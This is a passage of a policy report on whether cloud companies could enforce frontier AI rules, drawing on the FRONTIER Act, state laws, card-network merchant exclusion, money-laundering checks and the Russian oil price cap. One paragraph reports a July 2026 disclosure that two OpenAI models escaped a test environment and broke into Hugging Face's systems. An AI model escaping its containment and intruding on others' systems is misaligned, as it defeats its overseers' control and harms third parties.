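The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) goes much further in regulating developers. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it has six sponsors from both parties and went to two House committees the day it was introduced, also 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for larger companies. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. Very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government.

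If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to suspend training or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

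Of the developer bills, this one comes closest to making a cloud company refuse service. An emergency order would also bind any other person who has actual notice of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, which resembles the usual wording for court injunctions. If the Secretary sent the order to the cloud company running the suspended model, and the company kept running it, the company might well be in violation, though the courts would have to decide whether ordinary paid service counts as participation. An order would also bind the developer's affiliates, which could include a sister company with its own cloud business. Even on the broadest reading, the duty would arise only after the Secretary had named a particular developer and model, much as with a sanctions list. Providers would have no standing duty to demand proof from their other customers.

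California may legislate too. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system when its developer refuses to contain it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show beforehand that they could shut their models down. The recommendations as reported do not mention cloud companies. But a developer that has refused to contain its system may also ignore a shutdown order, and the state would then need someone else who controls the machines. If the developer rents its computing, that is the cloud company or the data-centre operator.

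### Documents that a gatekeeper could check

A cloud company that wanted proof of compliance today would have few documents to choose from. Some documents in the table would exist only if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

| Document | Who issues it | When | What it attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | The developer | Since January 2026 | The developer's own procedures |
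| California's registry of AI auditors | The state | In preparation | That an auditor has registered |
| Registration under New York's RAISE Act | The developer files, the state records | The Act takes effect in January 2027 | Who the developer is |
| Audit under Illinois's SB 315 | An outside auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance with procedures |
| Audit under the White House accord | An outside auditor | No legal deadline | Internal controls |
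| FRONTIER Act registration | The developer files, Commerce publishes a list | One year after enactment | Who the developer is and who owns it |
| FRONTIER Act audit | An auditor that the developer hires | Engaged by one year after enactment, then yearly | That the developer followed its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | A government-licensed assessor that the developer hires | Perhaps two years after enactment | Whether the developer's precautions are adequate |

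California's SB 53 is the model for the laws in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law's main purpose is to produce information for future policy. A published framework shows that a developer has described its procedures, which is useful to a regulator or a journalist, but a cloud company that accepted it as proof of safety would be taking the developer's word.

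Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set standards for AI auditors and create a registry of them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom moved their start dates earlier in September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit to do business in the state, so a developer without one breaks no rule that a cloud company could enforce. The registry would let a provider check that an auditor is genuine, but the provider would still have to get the audit report from the developer and understand it.

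The EU also has a public list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are powerful enough to need extra regulation. A gatekeeper could use the list to learn which developers the rules cover, but would need separate proof that they have complied.

A developer can pass an audit against its own framework even if the tests in that framework are weak. If the framework promises to test whether a model can help people make biological weapons, but the test is too easy to reveal much, the auditor would still confirm that the developer ran it as promised. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might rule out the worst tests. The independent verification organisation would then have to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

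Even this stronger assessment would not certify that a model is safe. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could accept a serious risk in a model that promised very large medical or economic benefits, and two competent assessors could reach different conclusions because they valued those benefits differently. A cloud company checking the result would be relying on an assessor's judgment rather than verifying a simple fact, though that judgment may be the best evidence available.

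The form of the assessment would also make it hard for a provider to use. The assessor would first write a detailed report listing any failings, and the developer would publish a redacted copy. The developer would then respond, and the assessor would sign an opinion on whether the response was adequate. That opinion is the closest the bill comes to a pass or fail, but the developer would have to send it only to the government. Unless Congress required the opinion to be published, a provider would have to ask the developer for it or infer the result from the redacted report.

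### Proof that arrives too late

Most of these documents are produced after a cloud company would want to see them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that newly qualifies as large would have 90 days to register, publish a framework and engage an auditor. A 90-day training run could be over by then. The licensed assessments would take longer to begin. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to license the first assessor. Developers would have up to a year after that to engage one.

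Some developers would never have to register, however powerful their models. A young company that had raised $5 billion and spent $2 billion on training, but earned only $10 million, would fall short of the $50 million revenue test and so would not be a large developer. A cloud provider would find no entry in the register for this company or for a developer that was breaking the law by failing to register. The provider could not tell the two apart without knowing the customer's total revenue and spending. The agency could solve this by also registering exemptions, so that every customer renting more than a given amount of compute had an entry.

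Annual audits are also limited because they assess a company over a past period. A developer might pass its audit in March and begin training a far more capable model in April. The bill would require assessors to update their findings within seven days of deciding that new information had overturned them. Providers could get these updates quickly from a register, but a certificate in their files would stay the same until it expired.

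Some of the documents may also disappear. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. A state that built a gatekeeper rule on its own audits could lose those audits. It is less clear whether the state could instead make cloud companies check the federal list, since that duty would formally fall on the cloud company rather than the developer.

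### Judging safety or checking a register

A law that made cloud companies gatekeepers would have to assign them one of Kraakman's two roles. They would be either chaperones, who judge a developer's precautions from its framework and test results, or bouncers, who look up the developer's name in a public register.

The case for letting providers judge is that they deal with developers every day and may notice a problem before any official does. But judging would expose more of a developer's secrets than an identity check does, and to companies with a stake in its rivals. Providers would also reach different verdicts, so a rejected developer could take the same documents elsewhere. If every provider rejected it, the developer might have nothing to appeal, because each refusal would be a commercial decision. Officials who privately pressed providers to reject a developer could also run into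 constitutional limits.

Providers' early warning may also be less useful than it seems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Anadolu. Under the FRONTIER Act, an incident like this would probably count as a loss of control, which a developer must report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the department kept an up-to-date register, such an incident could therefore appear there within days. A cloud company might learn of it sooner from its own monitoring, but would then have to work out alone what had happened and whether to cut off the customer.

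With a register, every provider would get the same answer about a developer. In the running example, the cloud company would establish who was renting the 20,000 chips and look that developer up. If the developer was listed as compliant or exempt, the company would switch on the chips and have a safe harbour, but it would refuse if the developer was suspended or missing from the register. Because the rental lasts nine months, the company would repeat the search regularly, or the agency would notify it of changes.

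Existing proposals already cover much of what such a law would need. The Commerce proposal sets out how a provider should identify a customer and its owners, and a new law could apply the same procedure to American customers. SB 1047's clause on computing clusters includes a shutdown requirement. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of developers. A provider would still have to watch for shell companies.

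A developer would get onto the list by filing a statement and paying a fee, so registration would prove only that the government knew who the developer was, not that anyone had judged its compliance. Requiring providers to check the list could still be worthwhile, because losing access to rented chips would hurt a developer far more than the fine for operating without registration. That fine is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a developer that has spent at least $1 billion in three years. As with the Secure AI Act, though, Congress could raise the fine instead.

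Making access to compute depend on a favourable assessment would be a much larger step. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with an unfavourable assessment could lawfully keep training unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an order. If a separate law required cloud companies to refuse that developer, they would be enforcing a licensing requirement that the developer's own regulator did not impose. The developer would need a way to challenge its removal from the register, because removal would cut it off from every provider at once. The rules for emergency orders, which include written findings, quick hearings and expiry dates, could serve as a template.

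How much providers could trust the register would depend on how independent the auditors and assessors were. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from hiring an auditor in which they had a financial interest, or tying an auditor's fee to the result. Licensed assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. But the developer would still choose and pay them, and an assessor with only a handful of possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The California panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers.

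The FRONTIER Act would also shield assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor's main risk would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the assessor had identified the failing and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That exemption would give assessors a reason to put problems in writing, but how strong that reason is depends on whether the government would revoke a licence when few other assessors could take over the work.

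## Measured results from finance: payment cut-offs and money-laundering checks

For decades, banks and card networks have helped enforce the law by refusing customers, and a few researchers have measured the results. The best measurements come from card payments, where sellers of counterfeit goods lost their merchant accounts and tried to open new ones. Money-laundering checks are a closer model for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in cloud computing because they apply to every customer, but how much crime they prevent is still disputed.

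### How card networks exclude a merchant

A card payment involves five parties. The cardholder gives a card number to the merchant, who sends it to its bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank uses a network such as Visa or Mastercard to ask the cardholder's bank, called the issuing bank, to approve the purchase. The money follows later, often within a day. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that the acquiring bank cares who its merchants are because customers can dispute a charge months after paying, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund.

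A card network's rules bind the bank, which in turn binds the merchant by contract. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), Mastercard can charge an acquiring bank $200,000 per merchant for submitting illegal or "brand-damaging" transactions. The charge can instead be $2,500 a day if the bank proves that the practice began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it, so a bank whose merchant had been breaking the rules for ten days might pay $25,000. After a notification, the bank has five business days to explain itself, or two if the case came from a government body. It must hand over the merchant's application, the names of its principal owners and its monthly sales, along with a plan to fix the problem.

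Banks pass this risk down to merchants. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a business in a high-risk category such as online pharmacy might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant with card sales of $1 million a month could therefore have about $600,000 held by its bank, which could use the money to pay fines. The merchant might lose all of it if someone alleged a crime.

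A fixed fine, such as $200,000, gives a bank more reason to drop a small merchant than to drop an AI developer that earns the bank millions of dollars a year. With a customer that large, the bank has more to fear from the network's harshest penalty, a ban on serving any merchants.

A shared list keeps excluded merchants from simply moving to another bank. Acquiring banks must check Mastercard's list, MATCH Pro, before accepting a merchant, according to The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*. A bank that ends a relationship for one of the specified reasons, such as excessive fraud, must add the merchant within five days, even if the merchant asked to leave. An entry lasts five years. Banks may still accept a listed merchant, but many refuse all listed merchants, and the merchants that do find a bank pay much more.

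### Tracing spam to a few banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which of spammers' suppliers would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam email and visited a large sample of the sites. They identified 45 sales organisations selling medicines, counterfeit software or imitation luxury goods. Most spammers were independent advertisers working on commission for these organisations, which ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery.

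The researchers then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 of the orders were authorised. The card issuer shared its transaction records, which identified only 13 acquiring banks behind the sales. Three of these banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, when each organisation is weighted by the amount of spam advertising its sites.

Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised names. But a new name could cost less than a dollar, and about 900 companies were accredited to register the common types. Merchant accounts took days or weeks to arrange, and even among firms that resell access to a bank, the researchers found none that would open one in under five days. A bank's refusal was more disruptive than a registrar's because the seller had fewer alternatives and each took longer to set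 up.

The 95% figure measures email rather than revenue, so an organisation that sent little spam but had many customers would barely affect it. It also assumes that all of an organisation's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases largely supported. More importantly, the researchers calculated how much business a refusal would interrupt without observing any refusals. They kept ordering from the major organisations for another four months and found only one new bank. This suggests that few banks were willing to take such customers, but the sellers were not yet under much pressure to look for other banks.

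### What happened after complaints

That pressure increased in 2011. In June, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required any bank signing up new high-risk online merchants to have at least $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners had also reached an agreement with payment companies that let them buy a counterfeit product, trace the payment and complain to the card network. The network would then find the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face a fine.

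McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed 25 pharmacy and 15 software organisations for about two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints. Nearly all the accounts named in complaints stopped appearing in the researchers' purchases within 30 days. The researchers then checked where each organisation took its next payment after an account fell out of use.

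| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Sellers facing complaints were much more likely to change banks, but only slightly more likely to stop taking card payments. Among software sellers, 38% of the accounts with complaints were followed by no further successful purchases, compared with 18% of those without. Among pharmacies, the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints did not increase closures there. The software result is based on only 16 accounts with complaints. If two of the six accounts with no further sales had been followed by a new bank instead, the share would have fallen to 25%.

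Accounts without a complaint also went out of use for reasons such as a nervous bank or too many disputed charges, so the comparison may understate the effect of complaints. It could also overstate the effect, because some sellers had learned to recognise and refuse test purchases. A seller that refused the researchers but still served ordinary customers would look as if it had closed.

Other evidence also suggests that the software campaign did serious damage. In November 2011 the organisation OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum exaggerated in writing that all the counterfeit software organisations had closed; the researchers could still buy software through new banks. The complaints also coincided with a banking crisis in the Baltic states that affected a Latvian bank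 several of the sellers used, so the brand owner did not cause all of the disruption.

McCoy and colleagues attributed the campaign's success to its persistence. The software company behind it complained about every organisation it could find, then about each new account they opened. A bank considering one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost immediately. The pharmacy campaign targeted a larger and more profitable market, but covered it less completely. Its targets included PharmCash, which lost accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened a new one at each, lost those after more complaints, and then moved to two banks in China.

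Switching banks was expensive even for sellers that survived. Finding a suitable new bank could take weeks, during which the seller lost sales. The seller would probably also lose the money its old bank was holding back, in many cases more than $1 million. Some organisations prepared by keeping several accounts open. One, 33Drugs, was using four banks at once, which cost more but let it redirect payments when it lost an account.

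### How sellers adapted

Over the two years, the 40 organisations used 30 acquiring banks, whereas three banks had handled nearly all the spam-advertised goods in 2010. The samples differ too much for a direct comparison, but sellers clearly moved when a bank acted against them, so no single acquiring bank was a chokepoint for long. The card networks, above all Visa, were the real chokepoint because their rules still applied when a seller changed banks.

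Many sellers then hid from the network what they were selling. Each card transaction carries a code for the merchant's type of business. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy transactions had the right code. After Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies, almost 50% had a false code over an eight-month period, and nearly 70% did in the last two months. Drug purchases appeared as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Banks often closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

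Sellers also tried to make test purchases harder. Some pharmacies phoned new customers to confirm their orders, and others required a photo of an identity document. These checks drove away genuine buyers. An advertiser for one pharmacy that required ID said only about 10% of orders were going through.

Only the owner of a brand could complain about its misuse, so two organisations selling counterfeit software removed the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits of other companies' software. Their banks kept serving them despite several complaints. A compute rule that only one agency or competitor could invoke might leave a similar gap.

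A later study, Park's (2016) *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that refusing payments also worked against illegal services that, for a fee, flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Action against their payment accounts limited what these services could do and made accepting payments riskier. Like the pharmacies, they depended on many small payments from strangers.

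### Blocking gambling payments

The campaigns against spam put pressure on the seller's bank, while American gambling law also uses the customer's bank. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets, and required regulators to write rules under which payment firms identify and block those payments. The bank that issued the customer's card can do this by declining online transactions coded as gambling. Levchenko and colleagues cited such blocking as a precedent for their proposal that American issuing banks refuse certain transactions from banks known to serve spam-advertised shops. They thought investigators could update this blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks.

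PartyGaming, a large online poker company listed on the London Stock Exchange, stopped taking American players' money as soon as the act became law, but its rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed in the market. In April 2011 federal prosecutors in New York charged people behind both rivals with bank fraud and other crimes. The prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised players' payments as purchases from invented online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and had offered to invest in small, struggling banks that would process the payments. Both companies stopped offering real-money games to Americans soon after the charges.

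The payment rules therefore did not keep out companies willing to pay for ways round them, and PokerStars and Full Tilt left only after a prosecution. PartyGaming's departure is also weak evidence for payment blocking, because it left before the detailed rules existed and while it faced a new criminal offence. The leading AI developers are more like PartyGaming, because they have well-known names and investors to protect. They would probably comply with a clear legal duty whether or not their banks enforced it.

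### Checking every customer for money laundering

Anti-money-laundering rules apply to all of a bank's customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The bank first identifies the customer and, for a company, its beneficial owners. Software then flags payments that do not fit the customer's profile, such as a café depositing ten times its usual takings. Staff review the flagged payments and report any that still look suspicious to a government agency, usually without telling the customer. The bank may keep the account open after making a report. In Kraakman's terms, the bank is a whistleblower when it reports a customer and a bouncer when it closes the account.

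Banks also have to assess other banks. In correspondent banking, for example, a small Caribbean bank might make dollar payments through an account at a large American bank. The American bank cannot see most of the smaller bank's customers, so it must judge whether that bank's own checks are good enough. A cloud company that sells through foreign resellers has the same difficulty.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. It first issued its recommendations in 1990 and requires governments to implement them domestically, according to *Deep Impact*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI. Assessors from other countries review how well each government has implemented them. A poor result can put a country on a public list, and foreign banks may then treat customers from that country with more suspicion.

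American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, according to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The large number could mean that firms are finding a lot of crime, or that they report anything doubtful because they risk a penalty for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

### Does it reduce crime?

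Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, has made the best-known case that it does not. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his main figures. Criminals generate an estimated $3 trillion a year, and the authorities recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times the amount recovered, and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) suggested, based on such figures, that the system might be the world's least effective policy experiment.

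The United Nations' estimate of the share recovered was also very low, at 0.2% in 2011, according to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* cites a Forrester Consulting estimate that financial institutions may spend over $200 billion a year on compliance. Spending of $200 billion would be about 67 times the $3 billion recovered, but Forrester's figure is for financial crime in general, so it may include work such as fraud prevention.

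The weakness of Pol's argument is that it measures success by the money recovered. Suppose criminals would make $3.33 trillion a year without the checks, and the checks discourage enough crime to reduce this to $3 trillion. If the authorities still recovered $3 billion, the recovery rate would be 0.1%, even though the policy had cut criminal income by a tenth. The rate would also be 0.1% if the checks had discouraged no crime. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how much crime there would have been without the checks, which is hard to estimate because almost every country introduced them.

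The recovery rate can also overstate what money-laundering checks achieve, because it can include assets seized without their help. For example, police may seize a drug dealer's house after an investigation that began with an informant and never used a bank's report. The $3 trillion total is also uncertain, because criminals hide their income. If the true figure were $1.5 trillion, the recovery rate would be twice as high for the same amount recovered.

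Pol accepted some of these limits. He had called the recovery rate an interim proxy in *Uncomfortable truths* (2018), and in 2020 he acknowledged that his findings could not be definitive. In *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (2020), Levi raises the more basic question of whether the checks are meant to reduce money laundering as a harm in itself or the drug dealing, fraud and corruption that produce the money. If a policy makes laundering slower and more expensive but doesn't reduce drug sales, whether it counts as a success depends on which aim the evaluator chose.

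The figures support the narrower conclusion that if the checks deter much crime, they probably do so by making criminal money harder or more expensive to use. Criminals have little reason to fear losing their money to the state, and research cited by Public Accountant puts a money launderer's risk of conviction in the United States below 5%. A dealer who must pay a launderer 10% to disguise his income has a reason to sell less. But some of that 10% goes to people who make a living by evading the checks, and none of the figures above show how large this effect is.

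Official reviews have not settled whether money-laundering checks work. Pol's *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) argued that the FATF's reviews claim to assess outcomes but often count activities and outputs, such as reports filed or assets seized, as outcomes. Levi, Reuter and Halliday, quoted in Pol's 2020 paper, similarly criticised the reviews for bearing little resemblance to what public policy researchers would call an evaluation. A government can therefore do well in a review by showing that its banks file many reports.

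Regulators could easily measure a compute rule the same way, by counting the certificates that cloud companies had checked. It would be more useful to record, before the rule began, what share of large training runs passed the required safety tests, and then see whether that share rose. Introducing the rule for some providers before others would give researchers a comparison they never had with banks. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a well-designed comparison might be inconclusive. Developers could also move to providers that the rule did not yet cover.

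### Who gets refused by mistake

The strongest evidence of harm from financial gatekeeping concerns lawful customers. Some of it comes from the card networks' own procedures. Mastercard may add a merchant to its MATCH Pro list while still investigating it for fraud, or after hackers steal its customers' card numbers. Many banks refuse everyone on the list, so The Green Sheet's account suggests that a hacked shop could have as much trouble finding a bank as a fraudster.

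A merchant that thinks its listing is wrong must ask the bank that made the listing to remove it. Until recently the bank did not have to reply, but new rules give it 30 days to do so. The usual ground for removing a listing is that the bank made an error, except where the merchant has since fixed its data security. A small shop could go out of business while it waited. A developer removed from a compute register would need a quicker appeal, decided by someone other than the body that removed it.

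Banks have also dropped whole categories of customer. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, and many other money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil won a court order that kept its account open temporarily, and the two sides settled the following year. Many Somali families relied on money from relatives abroad, and the country had hardly any ordinary banks to replace the service. Barclays could decide that the account was not worth the risk without having to show that Dahabshiil had laundered money.

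Whole countries have had similar trouble with correspondent banking. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) reported that about half of the banking authorities it surveyed and three-quarters of the large international banks had seen a decline in these relationships. The Caribbean seemed to be the worst affected region. The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had also had difficulties with banks. Delayed transfers were more common than closed accounts.

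These surveys are better evidence of how widespread the problem was than of its cause. Banks also close accounts because a customer brings in little money or because the bank is leaving a region, and respondents may not know the real reason. But the pattern is consistent with banks weighing the risk of a fine against their income from each customer. A charity that sends a few transfers a year to a war zone needs expensive checks and pays little in fees, so even a small risk of a large fine makes its account unprofitable. The nearest equivalent in computing might be a start-up in a small country.

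### How much card payments matter to an AI developer

All the sellers in the spam studies depended on a steady flow of small card payments, but frontier developers vary in how much they rely on cards. Suppose two developers each have annual revenue of $10 billion. The first gets 80% of it from card subscriptions. The second gets 10% from them and the rest from companies that pay invoices by bank transfer. Three weeks without card payments would deprive the first of about $460 million and the second of about $58 million, or 0.6% of its annual revenue. Neither spam study included a business like the second developer, so neither shows whether losing card payments would change such a developer's behaviour.

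Even the first developer might survive a payment cut-off longer than a counterfeit software shop. It could borrow or raise money from investors. It could also sell subscriptions through an app store that collects payment itself, unless the rule covered app stores too. Its acquiring bank would stand to lose far more by dropping it than the banks in Latvia or Mauritius did by dropping a pharmacy.

An AI developer would find it harder to hide than a counterfeit pharmacy does, though. The pharmacy can reopen under a new name the next day because its customers do not know or care who runs it. People look for a particular chatbot by name, so its developer could not easily take their payments through an unrelated business such as a car rental agency. Once a payment network had listed the developer, every acquiring bank would recognise it.

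Proving the violation would also be harder. A brand owner could show that a shop was selling counterfeits by buying one for a few tens of dollars, and any bank could understand the evidence. Buying a developer's product would not reveal that the developer had skipped a safety test. A card network would need a regulator's finding, and a regulator that had already made one against a developer as large as the second could easily fine it more than it would lose in three weeks without card payments.

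## Services tied to a certificate: ship insurance, oil sanctions, and AI insurance and lending

Since December 2022, Western insurers, shipowners and lenders have been allowed to serve a cargo of Russian oil bound for a third country only if the buyer paid no more than a set price. Most of them never see what the buyer paid, so they rely on a signed statement from the customer. This arrangement resembles the AI proposal more closely than card payments do, because the service depends on a document about conduct that the gatekeeper cannot observe.

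### How the oil price cap works

The G7 countries, the EU and Australia stopped importing most Russian oil but feared that a total ban on shipping services for it would disrupt world supplies. Russia accounted for about 11–13% of global supply, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). They therefore let their companies keep providing these services for exports to countries such as India and China if the oil sold below a price cap. The cap on crude began at $60 a barrel. In late 2025 the EU began setting it at 15% below the average market price over the previous six months, which gave a cap of just over $44 in January 2026, according to ECAEF's *Shadow fleet keeps Russia's oil exports beyond Western reach*.

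Guidance from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), divides service companies into three tiers by how much they normally know about prices. To be safe from penalties, these companies must hold the following documents.

| Tier | Companies | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil traders and commodity brokers | Invoices, contracts or receipts showing the price, with freight and insurance listed separately |
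| 2 | Banks that finance trades, ship agents, customs brokers | The same documents where practicable, otherwise a signed attestation from the customer |
| 3 | Insurers, shipowners, registries that give ships a national flag | A signed attestation for each loading |

The attestation confirms that the buyer paid, or will pay, no more than the cap. A shipowner needs it before each loading, but an insurer can obtain it up to 30 days after loading, by which time the tanker may have delivered the oil. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, need only a clause in their policies that excludes cargoes in breach of sanctions.

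A company that keeps these records for five years and relies on them in good faith has a safe harbour. OFAC will not penalise it even if the customer lied, unless the company knew or had reason to know. To keep this protection when a customer refuses to sign, the company must report the refusal to OFAC and stop doing business with that customer.

OFAC's sample wording lets a customer attest that it has seen the price documents or, where that is impractical, that it has a signed attestation from someone else. An insurer may therefore rely on a shipowner who relies on a trader, when only the trader has seen an invoice. A cloud company that accepted a reseller's word about the final customer's licence would be in the same position as the insurer.

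In December 2023 OFAC began to expect an attestation for each loading and a breakdown of other costs. Without the breakdown, a seller could invoice the oil at the cap and recover the rest through freight. If the cap is $60, the market price is $70 and the cargo is 700,000 barrels, the seller could charge $60 a barrel and have a shipping company it controls add $7 million to the freight bill. The attestation would still match the oil invoice. OFAC treats unreasonable freight or insurance charges as a sign of evasion.

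### False papers

OFAC designed the safe harbour with falsified records in mind, but there is no known published estimate of how many attestations are false. A false attestation looks like a true one, and the company that receives it has little reason to investigate unless something seems wrong. Enforcement reveals only some of the cheating. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned five oil traders for allegedly circumventing its restrictions, according to gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*. Their methods may not have included false attestations.

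False flags are easier to count, because anyone can ask a country whether a ship is on its register. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) found 63 tankers under false flags at the end of February (*February 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, 2026). That month, 23 ships flying false flags delivered €800 million of Russian oil. By the end of June, CREA's count of falsely flagged tankers had fallen to 45 (*June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, 2026). Some of the decline may reflect ships switching to the Russian flag rather than leaving the trade.

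### The fleet outside Western insurance

A Russian exporter that can do without Western services does not need a false attestation. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Western companies owned and insured most of the ships carrying Russian oil, according to the economist Harris in *The one problem with Russia's shadow fleet Europe still hasn't addressed*. From late 2022, obscure holding companies bought old tankers, often at inflated prices, and this "shadow fleet" grew by about seven ships a month. PISM puts its size at roughly 700 ageing tankers.

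According to CREA, shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's crude exports in February 2026, and tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried the other 33%. In June those Western-linked tankers carried 43% of Russia's seaborne oil, but that figure does not appear to be limited to crude, so the two figures don't show that Western companies regained business. The shares also don't measure compliance with the price cap, because a cargo on a Western tanker may have a false attestation and one on a shadow tanker may have sold below the cap.

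The fleet reportedly cost Russia $14 billion to build, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*. RUSI estimates that it generates $85 billion a year for the Kremlin, according to the copy of that commentary on WiredGov (2026). If Russia had sold the same oil at 15% less, it would have received about $72 billion, so the fleet could earn back its cost in a little over a year. This rough calculation leaves out running costs and the discounts that buyers of sanctioned oil demand. It also attributes the whole fleet to the cap, although Western import bans would have made Russia look for more tankers anyway, for longer voyages to Asia. Even so, the cap made Russia spend heavily on a substitute that was probably worth the money.

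Shadow tankers still need a flag and some kind of insurance. Harris blames countries such as Sierra Leone and Cameroon for letting barely seaworthy ships on their registers carry inadequate cover from weak Russian insurers. In November 2026 the EU sanctioned one Russian insurer for covering a tanker already on the EU's blacklist, according to PortNews' *EU sanctions tanker owners and managers tied to Russian oil trade*. PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026) reports that a week later the European Commission proposed banning every tanker with Russian insurance, but all 27 member states would have to agree.

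Governments also disagree about whether to replace the price cap with a full ban on services. The Commission proposed banning European shipping services for Russian crude in February 2026. Greece and Malta, which have shipping interests in the trade, replied that a ban would only move more oil onto shadow tankers. In April the EU postponed it indefinitely, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Defers its Plan to Fully Ban Maritime Services for Russian Oil* (2026). Harris also opposes a ban, because the West would lose its remaining influence over the trade, while PISM's *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* recommends one. The answer depends largely on how fast Russia can find more ships. A ban would cut its exports if it couldn't find them, but if it could buy them within months, Western companies would lose both the business and their ability to monitor it. Before ordering cloud companies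 to drop a developer, governments would similarly have to judge how easily it could find spare chips abroad.

### Why a port is harder to avoid than an insurer

Ordinary ship certification also depends on documents, but port officials can compare them with the ship. International conventions require tankers to carry certificates covering their construction, safety equipment and insurance against oil spills. Officials can board a visiting tanker, check the certificates, inspect the ship, and hold it in port until the owner fixes any serious defect. Countries that have joined the main convention on oil spills must also ensure that tankers using their ports have spill insurance.

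A shipowner can shop around for a lenient insurer or flag, but has to unload where the buyer wants the oil. Unlike an insurer, the port inspector does not depend on the owner for business. The inspector can also test equipment as well as check paperwork, so a forged certificate will not hide a broken fire pump once the pump is switched on. Detaining the ship costs the owner money every day, without a court having to collect a fine.

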